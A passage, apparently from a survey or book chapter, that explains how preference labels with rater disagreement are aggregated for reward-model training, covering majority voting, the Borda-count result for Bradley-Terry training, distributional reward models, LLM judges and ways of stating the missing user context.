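Researchers at OpenAI had encountered the problem three years earlier. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had raters choose the best of four summaries or the happiest of four story continuations. Two hired raters made the same choice 46% of the time for summaries and 38% for stories, compared with 25% for random guessing. Two of the researchers agreed only about 60% of the time, though they had designed the tasks.

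They concluded that collecting and averaging more labels would not solve all the practical difficulties, and that it would be better, where possible, to give raters less ambiguous tasks. For instance, a rater could describe what is wrong with a summary or suggest a correction, instead of choosing between summaries. Two raters who disagree about which flaw in a summary is worst may still agree that both flaws are real.

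Pitis and colleagues cite this remark in support of stating the missing context, but Ziegler and colleagues were referring to a different ambiguity. Their raters knew that the task was to summarise a text, but it was unclear how they should weigh a small inaccuracy against a missing point. A better form can help with that. A form that asked raters to describe the flaws in the two PostgreSQL responses would probably show which reading each rater had adopted, but it would not show what the user wanted.

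Later projects have often kept the ambiguous task and removed the disagreement from the data. HelpSteer2 kept the three closest scores, dropped unreliable raters and discarded the most disputed samples, which together eliminated about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues recognised that some differences came from subjective preferences rather than misunderstanding, so they allowed scores to differ by up to 2 points as a compromise between losing data and keeping noise.

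These steps can hide disagreement about what an unclear prompt means, as an invented example shows. Suppose three raters give one of the PostgreSQL responses 5, 4 and 1, because two of them assume the user wanted a simulation and the third assumes a description. The scores are more than 2 points apart, so two more people rate the response, giving it 5 and 2. The three closest scores are 5, 5 and 4, which easily pass the final check. The response then appears in the dataset as one that everyone liked, with no record of the two raters who understood the prompt differently.

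Filtering is still standard advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using three raters per pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. When three raters choose between two responses, agreement is either 67% or 100%, so this rule discards every pair on which one rater dissents. It would discard 72% of pairs that split the wider population of raters 60/40, and 27% of pairs that split it 90/10.

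Researchers also use majority labels for evaluation. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn preference strength, uses one randomly chosen label per MultiPref pair for training and the majority label for testing. It ignores ties, which make up 26% of the annotations.

Reward models trained on filtered data score very well on the usual measures. One that Nvidia trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs scored 92.0% on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, which was the best result at the time. A smaller model, Llama 3 70B, scored 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2 and 73.9% when trained on a much larger set of comparisons from Anthropic. These results can't be credited to filtering alone, because HelpSteer2 also has newer responses and more detailed ratings. RewardBench designates one response in each pair as correct, so it doesn't measure how a model handles pairs on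 which sensible people disagree.

### The case for the majority

A model often has to answer without knowing who is asking. Suppose 60% of the people who send the PostgreSQL prompt want a description and 40% want a simulation. A model that always gives a description satisfies 60% of them. A model that randomly gives a description 60% of the time and a simulation 40% of the time satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average. If the model must choose one reading and answer, the majority reading is the best choice.

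This argument assumes that raters split in roughly the same way as users. Ouyang and colleagues provide some indirect support. They divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those of raters in the group left out. Preferences carried over well to new raters, but the new raters came from the same pool and were also guessing what other people had meant.

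The argument also assumes that misreading the prompt is equally bad in both directions. In Pitis and colleagues' model, an ideal rater weighs each intent by its probability and by how much the choice of response matters to someone with that intent. Suppose the description is 1 point better for the 60% who want it, while the simulation is 3 points better for the 40% who want that. The simulation's expected advantage is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points, and the description's is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points. A vote would still choose the description, because it counts only how many people prefer each response.

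Majority voting works best against careless errors. If each rater independently picks the wrong response 10% of the time, the majority label is wrong 2.8% of the time with three raters and 0.9% with five.

Some of this cancelling happens even without a vote, because a reward model learns from many similar pairs. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots in live products, describes reward models trained on individual reviews, including contradictory ones. The models still did well on test pairs on which several reviewers had agreed. This is good evidence that scattered errors do little damage, though the test excluded pairs on which reviewers were divided.

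Taking the majority label cancels out raters' errors only if they make them independently. Ziegler and colleagues found that a majority of three raters preferred their model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copying is quick to check and usually keeps a summary accurate, and the researchers suspected that some raters checked for little besides copying. Adding raters with the same habit would only have confirmed the result, and a majority vote likewise can't correct an assumption about users that most raters share.

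It is also hard to tell from a vote whether the dissenter made an error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, notes that a 2–1 split may mean that one rater has a different threshold for what is offensive or that one misread the post. Outvoting a rater who misread the post improves the data. But a rater who understood an unclear prompt in a reasonable, less common way has supplied correct information about what some users want, and a vote removes that information too.

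### Rankings that survive disagreement

Developers also use preference labels to rank finished models, where disagreement over single prompts may matter less. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tests this by comparing pools of raters who judged the same responses. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts rated each pair of responses. Because a pool of two has no majority when it splits, Jha's main analysis covers only the 2,885 of 10,461 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other.

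The pools gave different answers on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties as answers, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%, but both ranked the dataset's six models in the same order. Jha found the same pattern in MT-Bench, an older benchmark with six other models, where the benchmark's creators and recruited experts had judged some of the same responses. The two groups gave different answers on 30.5% of 246 comparisons and chose opposite winners on 8.5%, but their rankings were also identical.

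A model's rank depends on its average result over many comparisons, so reversals in its favour largely cancel those against it. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. This could easily have changed the ranking, since two models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha repeatedly resampled the pairs, at least one model changed position in 28% of the runs. With more models in the same range of win rates, the gaps between them shrink, and Jha estimates the probability of a change at 86% for ten models and over 99.9% for twenty.

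The result also depends somewhat on how split pools are handled. The two experts disagreed on half of all the pairs, so including every pair requires a rule for choosing each pool's winner. The ranking stayed the same under four of the five approaches Jha tried, even one under which the pools chose opposite winners on 29.8% of pairs. Under the fifth, four of the six models changed rank.

With only two raters per pool, it is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from expertise. If experts and crowd workers had identical opinions, and every pair split both groups 82/18, chance alone would produce opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs on which both pools were unanimous, ignoring ties. Jha doesn't report what happens when each crowd worker is paired with an expert instead, which would help separate the effect of expertise from chance.

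The finding supports taking the majority label in one respect, because a comparison of a few clearly separated models can be sound even if many individual labels would change with different raters. But a reward model is trained on the individual labels, and Jha expects it to inherit their instability, though the paper doesn't test this.

### What a vote does to a 60/40 split

Suppose a dataset contains many prompts like the PostgreSQL one, and 60% of raters would prefer response A on each. If developers keep every label, the best-fitting score gap is again ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points.

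Suppose they hire three raters per pair and keep only the majority label. A wins if all three raters choose it (probability 0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two do (probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). The majority label therefore favours A on 64.8% of these pairs, and the best-fitting gap rises by 50% to ln(0.648/0.352) = 0.61, even though the raters' opinions haven't changed.

Discarding every pair on which the raters disagree has a stronger effect. All three raters choose A on 21.6% of pairs and B on 6.4%, so A wins 77% of the pairs that remain. The gap becomes ln(0.216/0.064) = 1.22, exactly three times the original.

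| Raters who prefer A | Every label | Majority of three | Majority of five | Only unanimous pairs, three raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.22 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.64 | 2.54 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 2.79 | 4.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 4.75 | 6.59 |

Hiring more raters makes the distortion worse. With a large enough panel, A would win almost every vote on a 60/40 prompt, and the labels would look as if almost nobody preferred B. This is useful if the 40% are making mistakes, but misleading if they read the prompt differently.

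Keeping every label doesn't necessarily preserve both readings in the final language model, however. Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the model that best balances a high score against staying close to its starting point. The probability of each response is proportional to

starting probability × exp(score / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting point. If the language model is initially as likely to give response A as response B, the odds of A after training are exp(gap / β) to 1. With β = 1, a gap of 0.41 gives A a probability of 60%, which matches the raters. With β = 0.1, a value that Ziegler and colleagues used for one of their tasks, the same gap gives 98%, and the majority-vote gap of 0.61 gives 99.8%. These figures assume that developers don't rescale the scores, and real training usually stops short of the optimum. Still, a weak penalty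 turns even an accurate record of a 60/40 split into a near-certain answer. Someone who defends the majority view would welcome this, since always giving the majority answer satisfies the most users.

### How reward models score divided pairs

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on aggregated preferences can't distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. In theory, a model trained on every rater's label could, because it would learn to score the two responses almost equally when raters split evenly and far apart when they all agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either aggregated labels or every rater's label, and examining their scores on unseen pairs.

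One type of model learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings directly. After training on aggregated ratings, it scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner. The average gap was 1.22 points on diverging pairs. On the most divided pairs, where each response had at least one strong supporter, it was 1.34 points, or 85% of the gap on agreed pairs. The model did produce smaller gaps, averaging 0.86 points, when most raters had called the pair a tie.

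Training on majority labels made the Bradley-Terry model more confident than training on every label. On MultiPref pairs with an agreed winner, the model trained on majority labels gave the response it favoured an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for the model trained on every label. On agreed ties, the figures were 66% and 58%. But Zhang and colleagues found that the model trained on every label was still about as confident on diverging pairs as on agreed ones.

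They also measured how well a small score gap identifies pairs on which raters strongly diverged. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen pair on which raters strongly diverged has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which they didn't. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
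| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Predicted ratings, aggregated | – | 0.488 |
| Predicted ratings, every rating | – | 0.481 |
| Skywork (27 billion parameters) | 0.494 | – |
| Nemotron (70 billion parameters) | 0.400 | – |

All of the values are below 0.5. Strongly diverging pairs are only a small share of the 500 MultiPref test pairs, so the margin of error is roughly 0.08 and most of these results are consistent with chance. Nemotron's value is low enough to suggest that it was more decisive on the diverging pairs. Skywork and Nemotron were leading reward models at the time and much larger than the 8-billion-parameter models that Zhang and colleagues trained, so small size doesn't explain the failure.

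A likelier explanation is that these models score each response separately and learn which features tend to win across the whole dataset. If longer responses win most comparisons, a longer response will score higher even on a prompt where raters were split over length. The same could happen with a generally popular interpretation of a prompt. Zhang and colleagues got better results from reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response.

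### How often LLM judges name a winner

Developers increasingly use a language model instead of human raters to judge which of two models is better. Zhang and colleagues gave an LLM judge the same kinds of pairs, using the prompt from a popular benchmark, and counted how often it picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| Raters' preferences | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
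| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly diverging | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge declared ties for more than half of the MultiPref pairs that raters had called equal, but it named a winner just as often when raters diverged as when they agreed. With only 500 test pairs, the true difference between those two rates could be several points in either direction. On HelpSteer2, the judge named a winner somewhat less often for diverging pairs in general, but not for strongly diverging ones.

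Whether this is a fault depends on the judge's purpose. A judge meant to predict the majority choice should name a winner when annotators split 60/40. Zhang and colleagues think the judge should declare a tie in such cases, because either response may suit a reasonable user. Ideally, even a judge that predicts the majority would indicate that the verdict was close.

The verdicts also depend on factors unrelated to the user. Jha tested three LLM judges on MultiPref and found that swapping the order of the two responses reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the judge. All three agreed with crowd workers more often than with experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, so a judge's reported agreement with humans depends partly on which humans it was compared with. When a benchmark adds up such verdicts, a model can lose points for choosing an interpretation that 40% of users would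 have preferred.

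## Keeping the disagreement and learning a distribution of rewards

Developers who see disagreement as information can keep every rater's label and train the reward model to predict a spread of scores for each response instead of a single score. One theoretical reason to do this is that when labels conflict, the standard method ranks responses by a voting rule that can put an answer to the most common reading of a prompt above an answer that would serve everyone. Models that predict a spread detect divided raters better than single-score models, but only modestly better than chance. A spread also doesn't show which reading a particular user had in mind.

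### The voting rule inside Bradley-Terry training

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse what a reward model learns when hidden context affects the labels. Hidden context is anything that influences a label but isn't recorded in the dataset, such as the rater's identity, a lapse of judgment, or the criterion the rater applied. How a rater interprets an unclear prompt also fits this definition.

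Their opening example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. A model trained on their feedback will mention the grant less often, which is slightly better for most users but a serious loss for students who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the voting rule in the 18th century. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of winning a comparison:

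Borda(a) = average over all responses b of P(a preferred to b)

A response that always beats the others has a Borda count close to 1, and one that always loses has a count close to 0. (When b is a itself, the probability counts as one half.) The theorem states that response a ends up with a higher score than response b exactly when a's Borda count is higher. It assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give each response any score.

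Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training adjusts each response's score until no further change would lower the loss. With the Bradley-Terry loss, that point comes when the win rate the model predicts for a response, averaged over all opponents, equals the response's actual average win rate:

average over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = Borda(a)

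If we replace r(a) on the left with an arbitrary score t, the left side strictly increases with t. It is the same function of t for every response, because every response is compared with the same alternatives. So a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Ernst Zermelo found this equation before Bradley and Terry did, for data that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to human feedback with hidden context, where the data need not follow that formula.

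### How a response that covers both readings can lose

Suppose 60% of the people who send a prompt mean reading 1 and 40% mean reading 2, and raters split the same way. Response A answers reading 1, response B answers reading 2, and response C covers both but is slightly less focused. Raters always choose the response that is better for their own reading.

| Response | Value under reading 1 | Value under reading 2 | Average value | Win rates against the other two |
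|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |

C has by far the highest average value, but A wins the Borda count. (Dividing the totals by two gives average win rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 for A, B and C, which leaves the order unchanged.) Every rater who assumes reading 1 puts A first, even though C is nearly as good for them. The Borda count gives their slight preference for A over C the same weight per rater as the strong preference for C over A among the 40% who find A useless and C excellent.

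In the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these labels, A is 0.27 points above C, and C is 0.27 above B. If the language model starts out equally likely to give each response and the penalty weight β is 0.1, it will give A about 93% of the time after training. Users then get an average value of 6.2, when they could have had 9.

Processing these labels differently would not fix the problem. If C were a poor answer worth only 1 under each reading, it would still be everyone's second choice, and raters would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method that learns only from which response raters choose can always rank responses by average value. Numerical ratings could distinguish the two versions of C, as long as raters used the scale in the same way.

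The two rankings agree when hidden context shifts each response's value independently, with every shift drawn from the same distribution. An underspecified prompt violates this condition. In this example, reading the prompt differently changes A's value by 10 points but doesn't change C's.

A's win also depends on raters choosing consistently. In the intent model of Pitis and colleagues, a rater picks a response that is 1 point better only 73% of the time, but almost always picks one that is 9 points better. With this noise, C beats A in 56% of comparisons. The Borda totals become 1.27 for C, 1.04 for A and 0.69 for B, which matches the ranking by average value. A stays first only if raters who assume reading 1 choose it over C more than seven times in eight. A little inconsistency is useful here because the labels then carry some information about how much better one response is than another.

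The ranking also depends on the other responses in the pool. Suppose raters again choose without noise, but the pool also contains a weak response D, worth 1 under either reading. Everyone prefers C to D, while only 60% prefer A to D. C's total rises to 2.0 and A's to 1.8, so C moves into first place although nobody has changed their mind about A or C. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. In this example, it does so only if the pool includes something nearly everyone dislikes.

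They add that if developers reduce the labels to majority votes before training, the ranking instead follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majority votes a response wins. Without noise, A wins every contest 60 to 40 and ranks first with or without D.

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contain only two responses per prompt, and with two responses the Borda count favours the one that more raters chose. A three-way reversal could therefore arise only indirectly, as the reward model learns from many similar prompts. The theorem describes the training method's target, but it doesn't show how often real reward models penalise answers that cover several readings.

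### From a single score to a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should output a distribution of values for each response. In their simpler version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that response a beats response b is

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μa − μb) / √(σa² + σb²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. As with the Bradley-Terry model, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice. A second version divides the scale into fixed values and predicts a probability for each.

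They tested both on Anthropic data in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The training data didn't indicate which pairs were which. In the bell-curve model, the responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in value when it was trained only on the helpfulness pairs, and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness pairs. On the combined data, the figure fell to 53%, so the model's estimates reflected the hidden difference in what raters were judging.

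However, a model that learns bell curves from choices alone still has to give response C a lower mean reward than A if it correctly predicts that A beats C 60% of the time. This is because a draw from one bell curve exceeds a draw from another more than half the time only if the first curve has the higher mean.

Zhang and colleagues changed the method to use ties and the strength of each preference. Their model works as follows:

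1. For each response, the model outputs a mean and a standard deviation.
2. For a pair, it combines the two curves into one for the difference in reward, with mean μA − μB and variance σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB. The correlation ρ reflects the fact that raters tend to judge similar responses alike. During training, it is the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant.
3. Fixed thresholds divide this curve into five regions. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything larger is a significant preference for A. The same thresholds with a minus sign apply to B. The area of each region is the predicted probability of that label.
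4. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the raters' actual labels.

For one pair, the loss in the last step is

loss = sum over the five labels of p × ln(p / q)

where p is the share of raters who gave a label and q is its predicted probability. The loss is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Two pairs with the same gap between means can now look very different. In this illustration, A's mean is 0.4 points higher in both pairs, and ρ is zero.

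| Label | Both standard deviations 0.3 | Both standard deviations 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | under 1% | 30% |
| A slightly better | 40% | 18% |
| Tie | 58% | 18% |
| B slightly better | 2% | 15% |
| B significantly better | under 1% | 19% |

A single-score model that scores A 0.4 higher than B would predict a 60% preference for A in both cases, so it cannot distinguish two responses that everyone finds about equally good from two that split raters into opposing groups.

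Recording the strength of preferences can also change the ranking in the three-response example. Suppose the 60% who assume reading 1 mark A as slightly better than C, and the 40% who assume reading 2 mark C as significantly better. The curve that best fits these labels puts C about half a point ahead of A. This is a reason not to reduce ratings to binary labels, even when the spread is of no interest.

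### How well the models detect divided raters

Zhang and colleagues tested their models on predicting individual raters' choices and on identifying the pairs on which raters strongly diverged. They again measured the second task by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The bell-curve models rank a pair as more divisive when the two responses' means are close together and their standard deviations are large. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a model to predict what share of raters would give a response each score from 1 to 5. They measured a response's divisiveness by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s.

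| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bell curve, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Bell curve, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Shares of scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

With the new loss, the bell-curve model was as accurate as the Bradley-Terry model, so a model can predict a spread without losing accuracy. The best AUROC values, 0.615 and 0.648, are clearly better than those of the single-score models, which were all below 0.5.

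These AUROC values are still low for practical use. Strongly diverging pairs make up 11% of MultiPref, or about 55 in every 500. If the divisiveness scores of the two kinds of pair follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.615, the 50 pairs out of 500 that the model ranks as most divisive would include about 10 of the 55, compared with five or six in a random selection of 50. If a fifth of those 10 involved an underspecified prompt, as in the hand-coded sample of diverging pairs, the top 50 would include about two diverging pairs with underspecified prompts.

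Later work has tried to improve the predicted spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a flaw in bell-curve models trained only on which response won. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the size of a standard deviation has no fixed meaning. (The thresholds that Zhang and colleagues use prevent this, since doubling everything would push more pairs past the 1.5 mark.)

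Fang and colleagues prove that two extra facts about each response are enough to determine the mean and standard deviation of its reward. These are the probability that it clears a low bar for quality and the probability that it clears a high one. For example, if the bars are at −1 and 1, and 84% of judgments place a response above the low bar and 16% above the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 1. With 60% and 40% instead, the mean is still 0, but the standard deviation rises to about 4 because fewer judgments fall between the bars.

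Among models trained on MultiPref, the version without bars reached 73.2% accuracy on RewardBench, little better than Bradley-Terry's 71.7%. A version with bars reached 80.4%. Fang and colleagues got the bar labels from stronger AI models, with one quality score per response, rather than from a range of people, so some of the gain may come from the stronger models' knowledge of what a good answer looks like. On PPE-P, a test of human preferences, the same version with bars scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%.

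A bell curve is also the wrong shape for the rewards on an underspecified prompt. Response A would get a reward of 10 from 60% of users and 0 from the rest, which gives a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4.9. A bell curve fitted to these rewards peaks at 6, which no user would give. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with diffusion, a technique common in image generators. Its model starts from a random number and removes noise step by step until a plausible reward remains. Running the model 32 times gives 32 rewards, which can form several separate clusters.

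They compared the results with individual ratings in HelpSteer2, where 24% of responses had received both low and high scores for helpfulness. The model predicted several clusters for 63.2% of these polarised responses, but also for 37.6% of the responses on which raters differed by at most 1 point. The second group is much larger, so it accounts for nearly half of the responses for which the model predicted several clusters. The extra flexibility hasn't made the model noticeably more accurate. It averaged 66.2% across standard benchmarks, compared with 66.1% for an earlier bell-curve model, though the two had different training data.

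Models that predict disagreement over ratings have a similar weakness. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports that predicted disagreement rises with actual disagreement but clusters in the middle of the range, so the models barely distinguish moderate disagreement from severe. The rating distributions they learn from are also uncertain, because three to five ratings give only a rough estimate of how a large population would split.

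### Finding divisive prompts in a benchmark

Even a weak detector can be useful for choosing which prompts to inspect. Zhang and colleagues applied theirs to WildBench, where an LLM judge scores each model's answers. They took the answers of the five top-ranked models, used the model that predicts scores from 1 to 5 to compute how divisive each answer was, and averaged the results for each prompt. They then read the 50 most divisive prompts (the top 5%).

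In 21 of the 50, the disagreement was probably about whether to comply or refuse, and the LLM judge favoured the complying answer every time. Another 8 were underspecified. In 6 of these, at least one model asked for clarification instead of answering, and that reply lost in 5. One user wanted three natural Spanish translations of an obscure and suggestive English phrase. The judge gave 8 points to GPT-4 Turbo, which noted that the phrase was ambiguous and offered three translations anyway, and 2 to Gemini 1.5, which asked what the phrase meant.

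Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they illustrate how a benchmark can penalise developers who train a model to ask clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. That would make the scores fairer, but a benchmark with only uncontroversial prompts can't measure how well a model handles unclear ones.

The search may not be an efficient way to find underspecified prompts. Zhang and colleagues don't report how common these prompts are in the rest of WildBench, so the 16% has no direct baseline. Malaviya and colleagues found that 18% to 20% of queries from other collections were ambiguous or incomplete. They used a looser definition, but their figures don't suggest that underspecified prompts are concentrated among the most divisive ones. The detector does seem to find disputes over refusals, perhaps because refusals are more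 likely to receive both 1s and 5s.

### Disagreement as something worth preserving

So far, the reasons for keeping disagreement have been practical. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (German for "an end in itself"), Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that keeping human label variation should be a goal of system design, whether or not it improves predictions. By human label variation they mean legitimate disagreement between people with different perspectives, as distinct from errors such as a misread instruction or a slip of the mouse. Researchers first treated this variation as noise, and later as a signal that could improve a model's performance.

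Their argument starts from the purpose of preference data, which is to teach a model what people value. People value different things, so a dataset with one label per pair misrepresents their values. This mattered less when language software did narrow jobs such as finding names in a text. Chatbots now advise large numbers of people, and there is evidence that they can influence users' decisions and political beliefs, so a false consensus in the training data could affect a whole society.

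Xu and colleagues want developers to recruit raters as a survey organisation would, with quotas that reflect the population the model will serve, and to publish each rater's labels. They also suggest collecting several kinds of feedback, because a forced choice between two responses loses detail even if every label is kept. Where only one decision is possible, they point to the example of courts, which issue a binding majority ruling but keep dissenting opinions on record. They accept that this costs more and that telling variation from error remains difficult.

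The argument is strongest for disagreements about values, such as how cautious a model should be about a risky subject. It fits underspecified prompts less well, because two raters who read "Pretend you are a postgresql server" differently may have identical values. Xu and colleagues count genuine task ambiguity as part of human label variation and say that such variation "cannot and should not be eliminated". But one more sentence from the user would eliminate this disagreement without losing anyone's perspective. The reason to keep both labels is practical, since they show which readings are plausible.

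Their recommendation to publish individual labels doesn't depend on the philosophical argument. Developers who want a majority label can compute it from the individual labels, which can't be recovered from the majority alone. Zhang and colleagues could do their study only because the creators of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 still had the individual labels.

### What a spread leaves out about the user

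Pitis and colleagues object that a distributional reward model leaves the hidden context implicit and so doesn't resolve preferences that depend on it. Suppose a model has learned that 60% of users value response A at 10 and response B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. This describes the population perfectly but doesn't show which group the person sending the prompt belongs to. Pitis and colleagues built pairs of responses in which the better one switches when the context changes. A model that sees only the prompt and the response can do no better than chance on these pairs, however good its distributions are.

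The separate distributions for A and B also don't show that the people who want A are the same people who don't want B. A developer who sees only a large variance can't tell that the prompt has two readings, or what they are.

One reply is that a model often has to answer without this information, and a spread of rewards can help it choose a safer response. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest ranking responses by a low quantile, the value that a response exceeds in nearly all cases. In the three-response example, that value is 0 for A and B but 9 for C, so C ranks first. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmfully. A standard reward model ranked the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases. Their model with fixed values, using the 1% quantile, did so in 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only 2 points lower.

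In ordinary use, the benefit appears to be small. Wang, He and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each response's average reward before choosing the best one, and accuracy rose by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test. Caution can also lead to a choice that is worse on average. If C were worth only 1 under each reading, the low-quantile rule would still choose it over A, whose average value is 6.

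A wide spread can also show that a reward model's ranking is unreliable. When Wang, He and colleagues excluded the 30% of comparisons their model was least certain about, its accuracy on helpfulness rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. A developer could send such cases to more raters, or train the language model to ask a question. But a wide spread may come from differing tastes as easily as from an unclear prompt, and asking what the user meant helps only when the prompt is unclear.

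Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) answer the objection more fully in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They replace the single reward model with a small set of complete ones, each with a weight. For every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer A should match the share of raters who prefer A. In the three-response example, one reward model with a weight of 0.6 would rank the responses A, C, B, and another with a weight of 0.4 would rank them B, C, A. Unlike separate distributions, this set of models preserves the fact that the users who want A are the ones who don't want B.

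Developers then train one language model on each reward model. They can show users an answer from each model, let users choose the model that suits them, or pick a model at random according to the weights. Showing several answers works well for a prompt with two readings, though it makes the reply longer. Random selection keeps the answers varied across the population, but it satisfies fewer users than always answering the majority reading.

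Letting users choose a model works only if the sets of preferences are real and stable, and anonymous labels can't confirm this. If 60% of raters choose the first response on each of two prompts, the totals don't show whether the same people did so both times. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that many different mixtures of raters would produce the same data, so they aim only to match the observed share of raters who chose each response. A user might also choose a model for its concise style and have to accept how it interprets every unclear prompt.

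*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes a way to fit the reward to an individual. It learns a shared set of building blocks from anonymous labels, then uses a new user's answers to a few preference questions to work out how to combine them. This suits lasting traits, such as a liking for short answers or a technical background, but is less suited to what someone wants from a single request. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* notes that the same user may need different responses when casually exploring a topic and when making a critical decision. Someone who wanted a description of a PostgreSQL server last week may want a simulation today, and their answers to questions about other prompts are unlikely to reveal the change.

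## Stating the missing context before responses are compared

Another approach is to add the missing context before anyone compares the responses, since neither a majority label nor a spread of rewards shows what a particular user wanted. A sentence such as "the user wants to practise typing database commands" removes the ambiguity in the PostgreSQL prompt for both raters and reward models. Reward models can learn to use such sentences well, but finding the one that is true of the person who typed the prompt is harder. In a test on real users' choices, contexts from a model that had not seen the user's choice helped much less than contexts from a model that had.

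### Choosing a context, then judging the pair

Pitis and colleagues divide the judgment into two steps, first choosing a context for the prompt and then comparing the responses given that context. They give the example of two responses to "Why is the sky blue?", one beginning "Light from the sun" and the other "Imagine a flashlight". The first is better if the context is "Be scientific", and the second if it is "Explain like I'm five".

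Developers who know their users can write the missing context for every conversation, and many already do so in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Raters can write down the assumption behind each choice. A model can also infer the context from the prompt, or the user can supply it.

Writing the context down lets other people see and correct assumptions that the label alone would hide. It also lets developers decide how to combine preferences from different contexts. Standard training combines them implicitly through the Borda count, which can rank an answer to the most common reading above an answer that serves everyone. With a separate score for each context, developers can weight the scores by how common each context is and pick the response with the highest average. This works only if a one-point difference means the same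 under every context, which annotators' choices alone don't guarantee.

### Dividing the error in two

Pitis and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of a reward model that works in these two steps. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two responses to a prompt x, and let Δ(z) be the difference for users in context z. The contexts don't overlap, and together they cover everything a user might want. If p(z | x) is the probability of each context given the prompt, the overall difference is a weighted average:

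Δ = sum over z of p(z | x) × Δ(z)

The reward model has its own estimates of these quantities, Δ̂(z) and p̂(z | x), and combines them in the same way to get Δ̂. Adding and subtracting the sum of p(z | x) × Δ̂(z) splits the error into two parts:

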